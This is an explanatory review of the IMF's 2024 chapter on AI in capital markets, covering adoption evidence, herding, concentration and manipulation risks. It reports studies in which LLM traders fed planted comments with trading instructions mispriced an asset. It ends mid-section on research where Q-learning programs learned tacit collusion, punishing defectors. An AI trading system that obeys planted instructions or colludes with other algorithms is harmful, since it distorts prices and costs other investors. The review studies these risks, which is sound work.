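# The IMF's 2024 Chapter on Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets

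## What is the chapter, and how much AI did it find in trading and asset management?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of about 190 member countries that lends to governments in financial difficulty and monitors the world economy. Twice a year its staff publish the Global Financial Stability Report, which assesses risks to the financial system. The *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) has one chapter on the near-term outlook, one on the effects of economic uncertainty, and a third on AI, "Advances in Artificial Intelligence: Implications for Capital Market Activities". Capital markets are where companies and governments issue shares and bonds and investors trade them, along with derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) and similar instruments.

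Eleven people wrote the IMF chapter on AI, led by Nassira Abbas, Dirk Jan Grolleman and Benjamin Mosk. Markus Pelger, whose simulations of competing trading algorithms appear in the chapter, was an outside adviser. The team wanted to know how far traders and asset managers were using AI, how this might affect financial stability, and what supervisors should do about it. There is barely any data on which trades involve AI, so they relied on interviews, patent filings, job advertisements, market prices and other organisations' surveys.

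Their verdict on the present was calm. The risks to financial stability "appear contained", they wrote, because most current use of AI extends what firms were already doing with machine learning and other statistical tools. They expected larger changes only in the medium to long term. They also saw ways in which AI could make markets safer, through better risk management, easier trading and closer monitoring. The dangers they sorted into four groups:

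- faster and more volatile markets under stress, especially if many AI models react alike
- opacity, as AI systems become harder to predict and trading moves to nonbanks (financial firms that are not banks, such as hedge funds)
- dependence on a few suppliers of AI models and computing
- cyberattacks and market manipulation, including fraud and disinformation

### Algorithmic trading is not the same as AI trading

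IMF staff estimate that algorithmic trading makes up about 70 percent of share trading in the United States and more than half of trading in futures (contracts to buy or sell later at a price fixed now). These figures measure automation rather than the use of AI, and the chapter does not estimate the share of trading that AI decides. In algorithmic trading, a computer program carries out the trading decisions, and the program may simply follow a rule, such as splitting a large order into small pieces and sending them to the market at fixed intervals. High-frequency trading, in which programs send and cancel orders at extreme speed, is one kind of algorithmic trading, and it does not require AI either.

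The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which supervises several large high-frequency firms, has defined its terms more carefully than most. It says algorithms account for about 75 percent of transactions on Dutch trading venues, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes Market Watch on algorithmic trading* (2023). Some of these algorithms only execute orders that someone else has decided on, while others make the trading decisions themselves. Both kinds can use anything from "(human) business logic to advanced artificial intelligence", according to the AFM's *Market Watch 8*.

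The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a 2022 study of high-frequency trading firms, gives the example of a program that buys a share whenever it expects the price to be higher one second later. Experienced traders could write the forecasting rule by hand, such as expecting the price to keep rising if it has risen more than 1 percent in the past ten seconds. Or the firm could train a model on past data, with a thousand input variables, to make the forecast instead. In both versions, the same fixed rule sends the buy order. Only the second version uses machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program gets better at a task by fitting itself to data, and it does so only to make the forecast.

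The AFM calls this implicit use of machine learning. Use is explicit when the model itself picks the action. The main example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties.

AFM also noticed that the wording of a question can change the answer. A firm may say no when asked whether it uses machine learning in its trading, but yes when asked whether its algorithms use the output of any machine-learning model, for instance to set a price. Any survey of AI in trading could have this problem.

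The IMF team told interviewees that "AI/ML" meant established methods such as clustering and decision trees, and that "sophisticated AI" meant newer ones. The newer methods included deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks), reinforcement learning, large language models (LLMs, systems trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language) and generative AI, which produces new text, code or images. The glossary at the back, however, counts clustering as sophisticated AI. Readers therefore have to work out which AI the team means when it calls AI in capital markets "relatively nascent." Generative AI is new, but the team dates the active use of machine learning in finance back about 20 years.

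### What the interviews covered and what participants said

IMF staff interviewed banks and dealers, asset managers, firms that run market infrastructure such as exchanges, AI vendors, academics and rating agencies, and received detailed responses from 27 of them. The IMF calls these interviews its outreach. Staff separately consulted ten capital market supervisors from advanced and emerging economies. The conversations covered current uses, expected benefits, how much autonomy AI might get in trading, risks, and regulation. Staff tabulated answers only for questions they could ask everyone consistently, such as which asset classes firms use AI for and which risks worried them most. The chapter attributes most of the other answers to "most participants" or "some participants", without giving counts.

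The percentages in the pie chart of who took part fit 25 respondents rather than 27. The slices are 28, 28, 20, 12 and 12 percent, which match groups of seven, seven, five, three and three out of 25. With 27, each respondent is worth 3.7 percentage points, and no whole number of them rounds to 28, 20 or 12. This doesn't prove a mistake, because staff may have left two respondents out of the chart or counted meetings instead.

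The IMF sought out people "directly involved in AI topics and business", so the sample leans towards organisations that already use AI, study it or sell it. These respondents can give a good account of what the leading users are doing, but their answers cannot show how common those uses are.

They mostly described AI as an aid to existing methods. Investing firms, such as asset managers and hedge funds, used it to extract trading signals from data, summarise research documents, help build portfolios and do back-office work. Their data included social media posts and regulatory filings. Banks and brokers used it for pricing, forecasting, risk assessment and customer service, and to automate more of their trading. Exchanges and academics mentioned using it to write and prototype code. Usually, a model produces a signal that goes into the firm's existing analytical system, and a human trader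 may make the final decision.

When asked which markets were adopting machine learning and generative AI, participants gave equities and derivatives 57 percent of the scores. Fixed income, foreign exchange and commodities shared the rest. A plausible explanation is that equity and derivatives markets are liquid, meaning that traders can buy and sell without moving the price much, and that they constantly produce public data for training models.

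IMF staff supported this with a chart, but it adds little evidence about how much AI is used. The chart plots eight asset classes by liquidity and by AI's promise, and in the caption the staff describe a strong correlation between liquidity and "current adoption of AI". They got the liquidity scores by asking a large language model to rank the asset classes from 1 to 10, though few people would dispute a ranking that puts shares above infrastructure. The other axis doesn't measure adoption, because it comes from a survey question about where investment managers see opportunities for AI to create value.

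All the participants expected a "human in the loop" for the next three to five years, especially when large sums are at stake. Most were quite uncomfortable with AI that invents and executes trades without oversight, and they considered a strategy that no human understands unacceptable. They gave regulation, risk management, legal liability and ethics as reasons. They still expected AI to make more decisions within rules that people set in advance, and high-frequency AI trading to grow in the equity market. A few raised the possibility of AI agents trading with one another.

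However, "human in the loop" can mean a portfolio manager who approves each large purchase, or somebody who sets limits in the morning and watches a screen. High-frequency trading is too fast for a person to do more than set limits and watch.

### Other evidence of adoption in 2024

Interviews with 27 interested parties were not enough to show how much AI was in use, so the IMF team added several other measures, each of which captures something different. Exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) in which AI picks and adjusts the holdings had less than $1 billion under management. These funds trade far more often than others, but their assets equal a few thousandths of one percent of the value of the US stock market. The figure covers only funds that advertise their use of AI, so it leaves out hedge funds and trading firms that use AI privately. It could also include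 funds that exaggerate their use of AI. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) lists "AI-washing", false or exaggerated claims about the use of AI, among the risks to investors.

Patent applications suggest much more AI activity. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, the blog post that accompanied the chapter, Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024) reported that AI content appeared in 19 percent of patent applications on algorithmic trading in 2017 and in more than 50 percent every year since 2020. These figures show where inventors see a future for AI, but not how much firms use it. The IMF team counted applications that mention the relevant terms, whether or not a patent office granted them, and the same invention may appear more than once if a company files in several countries. The totals are also small, at under a hundred a year for algorithmic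 trading. Trading firms also have good reason to keep their best methods secret, which would lower the count.

Diaby and Lim, two of the chapter's authors, explain in *Analyzing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Capital Market Activities* that the reason to look at patents and job advertisements is that transaction data do not reveal whether AI had a part in a trade. They obtained US job postings from the recruitment site Indeed and picked out "front office" roles such as traders and portfolio managers. The IMF team wrote in the chapter's main text that AI skills in these postings had "been increasing". But according to a footnote, the share of front-office postings with AI terms rose from 4.5 percent in 2019 to a peak of 6.6 percent in 2022, then fell to 4.9 percent in 2023.

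That is a gain of less than half a percentage point in four years, and the share fell by about a quarter at the end. A fall in postings doesn't necessarily mean that firms used AI less, since a firm that hired specialists in 2022 could still employ them in 2023. But the series is weak evidence for a forecast of rapid adoption on trading desks. Diaby and Lim observed that front-office postings outpaced those in the wider economy by less than postings across the financial sector did.

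A survey by the investment consultancy Mercer comes closer to actual practice. Mercer's *AI integration in investment management 2024 global manager survey* (2024) found that 54 percent of managers used AI in their investment strategies or research and another 37 percent planned to. The sample was 150 asset managers, according to InvestmentNews' *How do asset managers see AI?* (2024). The IMF team broke the results down by task. About 43 percent of managers had already integrated AI into their handling of alternative data, such as social media posts, and between 30 and 37 percent into market indicators, forward-looking indicators or the generation of ideas. Only 11 percent had done so for allocating assets and 15 percent for executing investment decisions, the tasks closest to trading. The managers were reporting on themselves to a firm that advises investors on choosing managers, so if anything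 they probably overstated their use of AI.

The IMF team called the Dutch evidence on machine learning in trading mixed. In the main text, they used a survey of energy traders and captioned its results "has not yet penetrated autonomous trading processes", referring to machine learning. In a footnote, they cited the AFM's finding that Dutch trading firms use machine learning in 80 to 100 percent of their trading algorithms.

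The two studies counted different things in different places, so their findings are less mixed than they seem. The energy survey is *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024) by ACM, the Dutch competition and energy regulator. It mainly covered power and gas for delivery within 48 hours. Only 12 respondents used or were developing algorithms for power and 8 for gas, and ACM did not examine the algorithms. Respondents used machine learning mainly to generate signals, but ACM added that in the power market they also used it in algorithms that decide whether to trade. The IMF's caption is therefore stronger than its source. The IMF team also cited a single page of this study for the broader claim that firms had not widely built autonomous trading agents with sophisticated AI. That claim may well be right, but responses from a dozen energy traders are not enough to establish it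 for capital markets.

The 80 to 100 percent figure also has a narrow base. It comes from four major proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money), according to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, and applies to their algorithms for liquid instruments such as shares and futures. The AFM warned that the results do not represent high-frequency trading in general. Nearly all the models forecast a price from hundreds or thousands of variables, mostly drawn from the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell). Hard-coded rules then sent, changed or cancelled orders. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in use, though most of the firms thought it might become promising.

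These four firms are better evidence about stock markets than the energy traders, and they should have been in the main text. By 2022 they were already using machine learning, under human-written rules, in the fastest part of the equity market. "Nascent" fits generative AI and autonomous decision-making, but not machine learning at firms like these.

### Surveys since the chapter

Participants in the outreach expected AI to spread and humans to keep control. No later survey repeats the IMF's questions, but several are similar enough to test both expectations.

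Mercer surveyed asset managers again for *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch* (2026). This time 55 percent reported AI integrated into the investment process of at least one strategy, 27 percent were running pilots, and 18 percent had no integration. Adoption may have grown since 2024, when 54 percent were using AI, because "integrated" is a stricter criterion than "using" and some of the earlier users would probably now count as pilots. Still, managers seem to have adopted AI more slowly than they planned. In 2024 only 9 percent neither used AI nor planned to, and Finextra's *Asset managers embracing AI but need to go further* reported that 21 percent meant to launch AI-driven strategies within 12 months. Two years later just 6 percent told Mercer that they used AI for decision-making. Automation (74 percent) and help with analysis (69 percent) were far more common, and few managers had AI in portfolio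 construction or trade execution.

The Dutch regulator AFM surveyed 323 firms, including fast traders, in the first half of 2025 for *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026). Of these firms, 53 percent used AI or planned to within a year. The share was 72 percent among the 36 proprietary traders, which also used AI much more directly in trading. Among the adopters in this group, 62 percent used it to predict prices and 65 percent to tune the parameters of trading algorithms.

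Thirteen firms in the survey, 29 percent of those with machine learning, reported using reinforcement learning. AFM had found no firms using it in 2022, though that sample was only four firms. AFM described its new results as in line with the earlier study, but they differ on this point. The firms that reported using reinforcement learning may not use it for trading.

AI agents, systems that act for a user with little or no human intervention, were less widely used. In the same survey, 78 percent of firms had no plans to introduce them within 12 months. AFM wrote in its April 2026 study of capital markets that fully autonomous trading by agents "is not widespread" and typically remains subject to "human-designed approvals and governance".

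Figures for finance as a whole are higher and easy to mistake for figures about trading. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75 percent of firms used AI, up from 58 percent in 2022. About 2 percent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions and another 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The survey covers financial services generally, so a chatbot or a fraud filter counts as much as a trading model. It is also ageing. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still uses the 75 percent figure but mentions that a new survey is under way.

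The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, also found in 2025 that firms increasingly use AI to support decisions, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes consultation report on AI in capital markets*. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers finance as a whole. It describes an industry moving from classical machine learning towards generative and "increasingly autonomous agentic AI systems".

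On the evidence up to April 2026, adoption has gone roughly as the participants expected, and AI has not become more autonomous than they expected. The evidence on autonomy is older than its publication date suggests, because the Dutch firms answered in the first half of 2025, and their plans for agents covered only the next year. AFM also pointed to a trend towards agents outside capital markets that could spread to trading. Participants expected to keep a human in the loop for three to five years, a period that ends between 2027 and 2029.

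## Could AI make markets faster, more volatile and more alike in a crisis?

The participants who expected people to stay in control still worried about how AI would behave in a crisis. When IMF staff asked about the risks of generative AI, participants named market concentration and herding, in which many traders make similar trades at once, among the largest. They thought herding was most likely if firms built their strategies on the same open-source models and trained them on similar data from the same vendors.

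### From a shock to a fire sale

IMF staff set out the danger in pieces, in several parts of the chapter. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A shock hits the market. It may be something the models have never seen in their data, as the pandemic was in March 2020.
2. Models at many firms, which learned from similar data and read the same news, reach the same conclusion.
3. They move into safe assets at the same moment, or reach their risk limits and shut down.
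4. Programs that normally stand ready to buy withdraw as well, so liquidity vanishes.
5. Prices fall further than the news justifies.
6. Traders who bought with borrowed money have to sell to cover their losses, which pushes prices down again and sets off more selling.

Forced selling by indebted traders is much older than AI, but AI might make traders' models more similar and faster to act. The IMF team also thought that AI could encourage borrowing. If better algorithms compete away easy profits, traders need more leverage (borrowed money) to earn the same return, so a market that is efficient in good times could be more fragile in bad times.

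The shutdowns happen because firms sensibly program their algorithms to cut risk or stop when volatility is high, which protects each firm from a large loss. In the survey of Dutch energy traders, 14 of 15 answers mentioned limits on positions and 13 mentioned limits on prices. But if many firms set similar limits, one firm's selling can trigger the next firm's limit, leaving the humans who take over with a large number of trades to handle.

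The IMF team gave the optimistic case equal space, in a table that covers liquidity, leverage and the links between markets.

| | If AI makes markets more fragile | If AI makes markets safer |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | Algorithmic trading spreads to more assets and regions, and so does the risk that buyers vanish under stress | Algorithms cope with a wider range of conditions, so they withdraw less often and cause fewer flash crashes |
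| Leverage | Traders borrow more as opportunities shrink | Firms manage borrowed positions more often, with more information and fewer delays |
| Links between markets | Prices move together more, and stress spreads | Some markets, including emerging ones, become more efficient and easier to trade in |

IMF staff also wrote that in normal times AI could make trading strategies more diverse by finding new opportunities. Strategies could vary on most days and still become similar in a crisis. Staff did not estimate the probability of either outcome and called the overall effect "highly uncertain".

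### What the market data show

To test whether markets now react faster, IMF staff used the minutes of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. The minutes are long and dense, and a language model can read them far faster than a person can. Staff selected releases after which the S&P 500 share index moved more than 0.2 percent within 15 minutes, and calculated how much of that move happened in the first 45 seconds. Fifteen of the releases came before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, and 15 came after it. In the later group, the index's move in the first 45 seconds was a better guide to its level after 15 minutes.

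Fifteen releases on each side is a tiny sample, and the cut-off is too early. The 2017 paper described a new kind of neural network for translation. ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, and for most of the "after" period few firms, if any, can have had an LLM able to interpret Fed minutes. Faster data feeds, older programs that scan for key phrases or a change in the Fed's own writing could explain the difference just as well. A cut-off in late 2022 would make more sense, but the Fed publishes minutes only eight times a year, so there would have been hardly any later releases to study. Even if LLMs were responsible, an early reaction in the right direction is a sign of efficiency and doesn't show that markets overreact.

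The evidence on trading volume comes from AI-run exchange-traded funds, which replace their holdings about once a month. A typical actively managed share fund does so much less than once a year, according to a blog post by the chapter's authors that CNBC Africa reprinted. IMF staff also plotted the turnover of three AI-run funds through the first half of 2020 and found that it rose in the March crash.

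Three funds are too few to establish a pattern, and the chart has no ordinary funds for comparison. Plenty of human managers also traded more that month. Turnover counts purchases as well as sales, so the chart doesn't show that the funds sold as prices fell. A footnote in the chapter also cites Chen and Ren (2022), who found that AI-powered mutual funds had lower turnover than funds with human managers. Frequent trading may therefore be particular to this small group of exchange-traded funds rather than typical of AI investing.

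The study of price jumps is much larger, covering five-minute returns for 235 US stocks between 2007 and 2024. The IMF's *Online Annex 3.1. Identifying Idiosyncratic Jumps in Stock Returns* defines a jump as a return that exceeds a threshold, which varies with the time of day and the stock's volatility that day. Jumps fell from about 0.9 percent of returns in 2007 to 0.5 percent in 2024. A US trading day has 78 five-minute intervals, so the average stock went from roughly seven jumps in ten trading days to four. Though rare, jumps account for about a tenth of all price variation.

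IMF staff then separated jumps in a single stock from those that coincided with a jump in the whole market. Single-stock jumps had also become rarer, and they were more common when the gap between buying and selling prices was wide, a sign of poor liquidity. The staff suggested that algorithmic trading had helped reduce these jumps by making markets more liquid.

This favours the optimistic scenario, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI, or even of algorithmic trading, from everything else that changed in 17 years. The sample also includes only stocks with data for the whole period, which leaves out companies that failed or were taken over. And the threshold for counting a jump rises on volatile days, so a violent day does not necessarily produce many jumps. On 12 March 2020, one of the worst days in the history of the US stock market, the method found two jumps in the main S&P 500 fund.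 The fall in the number of jumps is therefore encouraging about ordinary days but provides little evidence about crashes.

To study stressed markets, IMF staff used order data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with cancellations as a rough measure of high-frequency trading. As implied volatility (the volatility investors expect, as suggested by option prices) rose, cancellations fell sharply relative to completed trades. Hidden orders, which large investors use to avoid moving the price when liquidity is scarce, became more common. Staff read both changes as signs that algorithmic traders leave when markets are stressed.

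That reading is plausible, and it fits earlier research on US government bonds, where automation seems to have improved liquidity overall but may also have led to rare, extreme shortages. However, the cancellation rate is a ratio, and trading usually surges in a panic. If completed trades grow faster than cancellations, the ratio falls even if no high-frequency traders leave. Days with implied volatility above 60 are also rare, so those in the most extreme group probably come from one or two episodes.

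None of these data identify the trades that AI decided on, so they can't be used to test the central claim that AI models would act alike.

### Why similarity matters more than numbers

A small calculation shows what is at stake. It is an illustration and does not come from the IMF. Suppose that N traders each place an order, positive for buying and negative for selling, which varies around zero with variance s². Suppose also that any two orders have correlation r. The variance of the average order is then

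s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

The formula comes from adding N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by N². With 100 traders and s = 1, the standard deviation of the average order is 0.10 if the orders are unrelated (r = 0), because most purchases and sales cancel out. It is 0.55 if r is 0.3. With 10,000 traders, the first figure falls to 0.01 but the second stays at 0.55, because adding traders doesn't remove the part their orders have in common.

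The danger described in the chapter amounts to a correlation that is low on most days and rises sharply in a crisis. If r went from 0.05 to 0.6, the figure for 100 traders would rise from 0.24 to 0.78, even though no individual trader had become more erratic. We cannot tell from the formula whether the shared part is a mistake. If a company is worth less than it was yesterday, traders who all sell at once bring its price to the right level sooner.

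### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Economists often use "herding" more narrowly, for people who ignore what they know and copy others. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested LLMs for this at the Federal Reserve. They repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment with four LLMs: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the original, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader got a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time. They traded one after another, and everyone could see the earlier trades and the current price.

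The LLMs bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61 percent of decisions in one version of the game and 97 percent in another. The professionals had done so in 46 and 51 percent, respectively. When the LLMs ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

Part of this independence came from poor reasoning. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, the models calculated the asset's value from their own signal and ignored the earlier trades. In one round, after a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, an LLM with a bad signal bought anyway. It calculated that a 30 percent chance of 100 made the asset worth 30, but left out the other traders' sales, which were evidence that the asset was worthless.

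In the version with the 97 percent result, copying others would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions, but the LLMs never did it. When Hansen and Lee added a prompt that explained when to follow the crowd, the models did so in 47 percent of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A trading firm would tune its models for profit, which could easily make them herd.

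In *AI and Financial Stability*, Haoyang Liu of the Dallas Fed raised a more basic problem with the experiment. Almost all the information available to an AI is public, so it is unclear what a "private signal" would be in a real market. Liu also noted that the human results date from before 2009. The LLMs tested are now dated too. The experiment is good evidence that these models don't copy other traders by default, but only weak evidence that markets full of LLMs would be calmer.

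*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies a situation closer to a panic. In its game, a fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose between taking out their money now and waiting. Those who leave get 1 each. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, giving up 1.25 for every 1 it raises, and the investors who stay bear that loss. Staying is better if the fund's investments are strong. If they are weak, leaving is better whatever the others do. In between, the best choice is to do what the others do.

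The researchers ran the game with two kinds of AI. Programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, started with no knowledge and played 500,000 rounds. The LLM investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, all with the same instructions.

At first the Q-learners behaved sensibly. They all left weak funds and all stayed in strong ones, switching sharply at a point in the middle range. Then the researchers added a risk of default, so that even a good fund would sometimes pay nothing. The average payoff was unchanged, but the Q-learners now rushed out of sound funds too, including one with a 90 percent chance of paying out. By the paper's formula, an investor who stays in that fund can expect about 1.18 even if the other 29 all leave, compared with 1 from leaving.

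The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on even a cold one again. Each default lowered a program's estimate of the value of staying. The program experimented less as training went on, so it rarely learned that staying was usually better.

Default risk had almost no effect on the LLMs, which calculated the average payoff. They had difficulty in the middle range, where some copies left and others stayed. The copies had identical instructions but made different predictions about what the others would do. So using the same model doesn't guarantee the same decision, at least when a problem has more than one reasonable answer.

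The Q-learners are the more worrying case because they pulled out together without copying one another. They had all learned the same wrong lesson from the same kind of experience. But they were very simple programs, and a firm would probably notice an algorithm that kept abandoning good investments.

### How models can be wrong together without copying

Hansen and Lee tested whether AI traders copy one another, but deliberately did not test whether traders make the same mistake because they share a faulty source. Each of their traders drew a separate signal at random, so errors in the signals usually offset one another. If every model instead reads the same false news report and relies on its own reading, they will all sell together, even though each would pass a test for herding.

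One of their side experiments shows how this could happen. They changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision backwards, buying on bad news and selling on good, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If all the traders in a market had been using the older model, they would have made the same mistake at the same time.

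Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured shared behaviour directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, though they should have been unrelated, and the correlation was stronger for more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

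Using the same variance formula as in the illustration above, the researchers estimated that about half of a single model's leftover variance would remain no matter how many models traded, which corresponds to an r of nearly 0.5. Seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, so the link with capability needs a larger test.

They also simulated a market in which LLMs gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of LLMs grew. In another run, every LLM received eight comments per round claiming that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, and pricing errors grew with the share of LLMs. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Each round's orders moved the price that everyone saw in the next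 round, so the errors could build up.

This experiment is close to a worst case. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow instructions. Each simulated market also contained only one kind of LLM and had no well-informed investor to buy when the price fell too low. Still, the result supports both of the IMF's scenarios, because the models' similarity made the market better when the information was right and much worse when it was wrong.

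In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) also make a theoretical case that a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that many applications build on) is a common exposure that diversification cannot remove. This is compatible with Lee's earlier finding that LLMs seldom imitate.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, disagrees and sees the main danger in automated risk rules. Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated AI advisers that manage portfolios for many clients, using historical returns on 20 US stocks. Reliance on a few models caused crowding in particular stocks but did not worsen market-wide selling. The risk rules did, because they triggered sales in many portfolios when volatility or losses reached a certain level. Extreme selling was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with traditional automated advisers that held the same views but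 reviewed each client only once a month.

The result depends partly on how Kohli built the model. The advisers' opinions mostly move money from one stock to another, so a shared opinion could hardly cause a general sell-off. An AI that told all its users to get out of shares could have that effect. But Kohli's finding fits the IMF team's point about risk limits, which are already in use. Firms with entirely different models can still sell together if their limits are similar.

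## Could AI leave markets dependent on a few firms and harder to watch?

The interviews with market participants don't quite support the IMF chapter's heading "Market Participants Are Most Worried about Concentration Risk". The chart behind the heading shows each worry as a bubble sized by the share of participants who raised it, and one of the largest bubbles is "herding and market concentration". The chart doesn't show how many participants meant herding and how many meant market concentration, in which a few firms account for most of the trading.

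Herding involves many traders who act alike, while a concentrated market has few important traders. Participants from exchanges, asset managers and universities were especially likely to raise the combined worry about herding and market concentration. Vendor concentration, in which many financial firms depend on the same few suppliers of AI models, data or cloud computing, had a separate bubble in the chart.

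### A few large trading firms

AI could concentrate markets partly because sophisticated systems need expensive computing and scarce specialists, and a large trading firm can spread those costs over far more trades than a small one. Large firms may also have vast records of past trades and clients that rivals can't buy and that improve their models. Some participants worried about the cost of adapting advanced models to large data sets, which could put small firms at a disadvantage.

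As evidence of concentration, IMF staff charted the ten most active members of Euronext, which runs stock exchanges in several European countries, and a few of them dominate trading. Staff wrote that markets with a lot of algorithmic trading tend to be concentrated in this way, but data from one exchange can't show that without a comparison to exchanges where programs do less of the trading. The chart also doesn't separate members that use AI from those that don't, and some members may be brokers that pass on orders from many clients.

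AI could also help small firms. The IMF team expected generative AI to make trading programs easier to write and test, and to help investors enter markets such as corporate bonds, where they must first read long legal documents. Easier programming helps newcomers, but it doesn't give them an established firm's data.

### A few suppliers of AI and computing

Building AI systems is expensive, which favours large traders and may push small ones to rent from the same suppliers. IMF staff plotted the market shares of the three largest providers from 2019 to 2023 and found that cloud infrastructure was highly concentrated and AI software platforms were becoming more concentrated. Serious disruptions to cloud services also rose 54 percent, from 133.5 hours in 2022 to 205.3 hours in 2023.

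Two years are too few to show a trend, and the hours include severe slowdowns as well as complete failures. The chart also doesn't measure how many trading firms lose a service at once or whether they have a substitute, which matter more for financial stability. The market shares are a poor guide to dependence on LLMs, because the software category covers AI and predictive analytics platforms in general and the data end about a year after the release of ChatGPT.

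The IMF team wrote that if markets became too reliant on major AI providers, the failure of one could be like the failure of a clearing house, the institution that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. Markets weren't close to that point in 2024, because participants mostly described AI as one input among several. A fund that loses its AI research tool for an afternoon can still trade, but traders can't easily do without a clearing house. The comparison would fit better if many firms let rented models set prices or place orders.

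The chapter names open-source models as a possible way to reduce dependence on a few providers, since a firm can run one without relying on its developer. But the firm may still rent the computers from one of the large cloud companies. Open models could also make herding worse, since firms that use the same model could end up with the same strategy.

### More trading outside banks

Nonbanks hold over half of the world's financial assets, according to the IMF, whose team expected AI to increase their role. Supervisors require banks to explain how their models work and to say who is accountable for them. Some large banks also have old computer systems that are hard to adapt. Hedge funds and proprietary trading firms face lighter requirements, so they can adopt complex models sooner, and supervisors know less about how they use them.

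AI models could also make markets harder to watch. An AI system might trade across several asset classes, countries and exchanges, linking markets that used to move separately. A supervisor who examines one firm at a time could miss a problem that arises only when several firms' models interact.

The argument is reasonable, but the figure for nonbanks' assets does little to support it. Nonbanks include pension funds and insurers as well as fast traders, and business has been moving out of banks since the 2008 financial crisis, long before generative AI. The chapter has no data on whether AI has sped up this shift. In the later Dutch survey, proprietary traders were more likely than firms in general to use AI or plan to, which fits the idea that some nonbanks adopt AI early but doesn't show that they took business from banks.

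### Can one well-informed algorithm move the market?

A market with few traders may be easier to manipulate. The IMF team illustrated this with a simulation by Fan, Pelger and Yu, in which all the traders are reinforcement-learning programs. One program is better informed than the rest and holds one-eighth of the market's buying power. The less informed programs share the other seven-eighths equally, and the researchers varied how many of these there were.

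Prices strayed furthest from the asset's true value when only a few less informed programs were trading. With two, the market was most likely to produce self-reinforcing trends, in which the informed program started a price move and a small bubble followed. With more of the less informed programs, the informed program had less success and the price stayed closer to the true value.

The informed program can manipulate the market without being the biggest trader. It has 12.5 percent of the buying power, while each of two less informed programs has 43.75 percent. Manipulation is harder with twelve less informed programs, even though each has only about 7 percent. So a trader with better information seems to gain most from having a few large rivals that learn from its actions.

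The IMF team cited the study as forthcoming and described it only in a footnote and a chart. Pelger was also the chapter's outside adviser, so the simulation isn't independent support for the chapter's argument. The simulated market is also extreme. The chart's scale runs to a price gap of 10,000 percent, and there is no outside investor to sell when the price becomes absurdly high.

### How algorithms can collude without communicating

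The chapter also mentions that trading algorithms might collude, citing an earlier draft of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). A made-up example shows how colluding could benefit traders. Suppose a share trades at $100, and two speculators learn that it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

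| | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $108 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $106 | $18,000 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4,000 and 3,000 | $107 | $20,000 and $15,000 |

The pair earn most by both holding back, but each has an incentive to buy more. Other investors lose out because the price stays further from $112, so they learn less from it about the share's value. Human traders would normally have to agree to hold back and find a way to punish cheats.

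Dou and colleagues tested whether programs could get there alone. Their simulated market has informed speculators, noise traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore news about the asset's value, and a market maker who sets the price. The speculators are Q-learning programs, which keep an estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. After every trade, a program updates one estimate:

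new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. A program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as training goes on. Its inputs are the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. It has no information about who its rivals are.

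The programs colluded in one of two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they used a price trigger. In the example, a final price of $107 instead of $106 shows that somebody bought too much. The programs learned to hold back after a moderate price move and to trade aggressively after a large one, which punishes any program that stops colluding.

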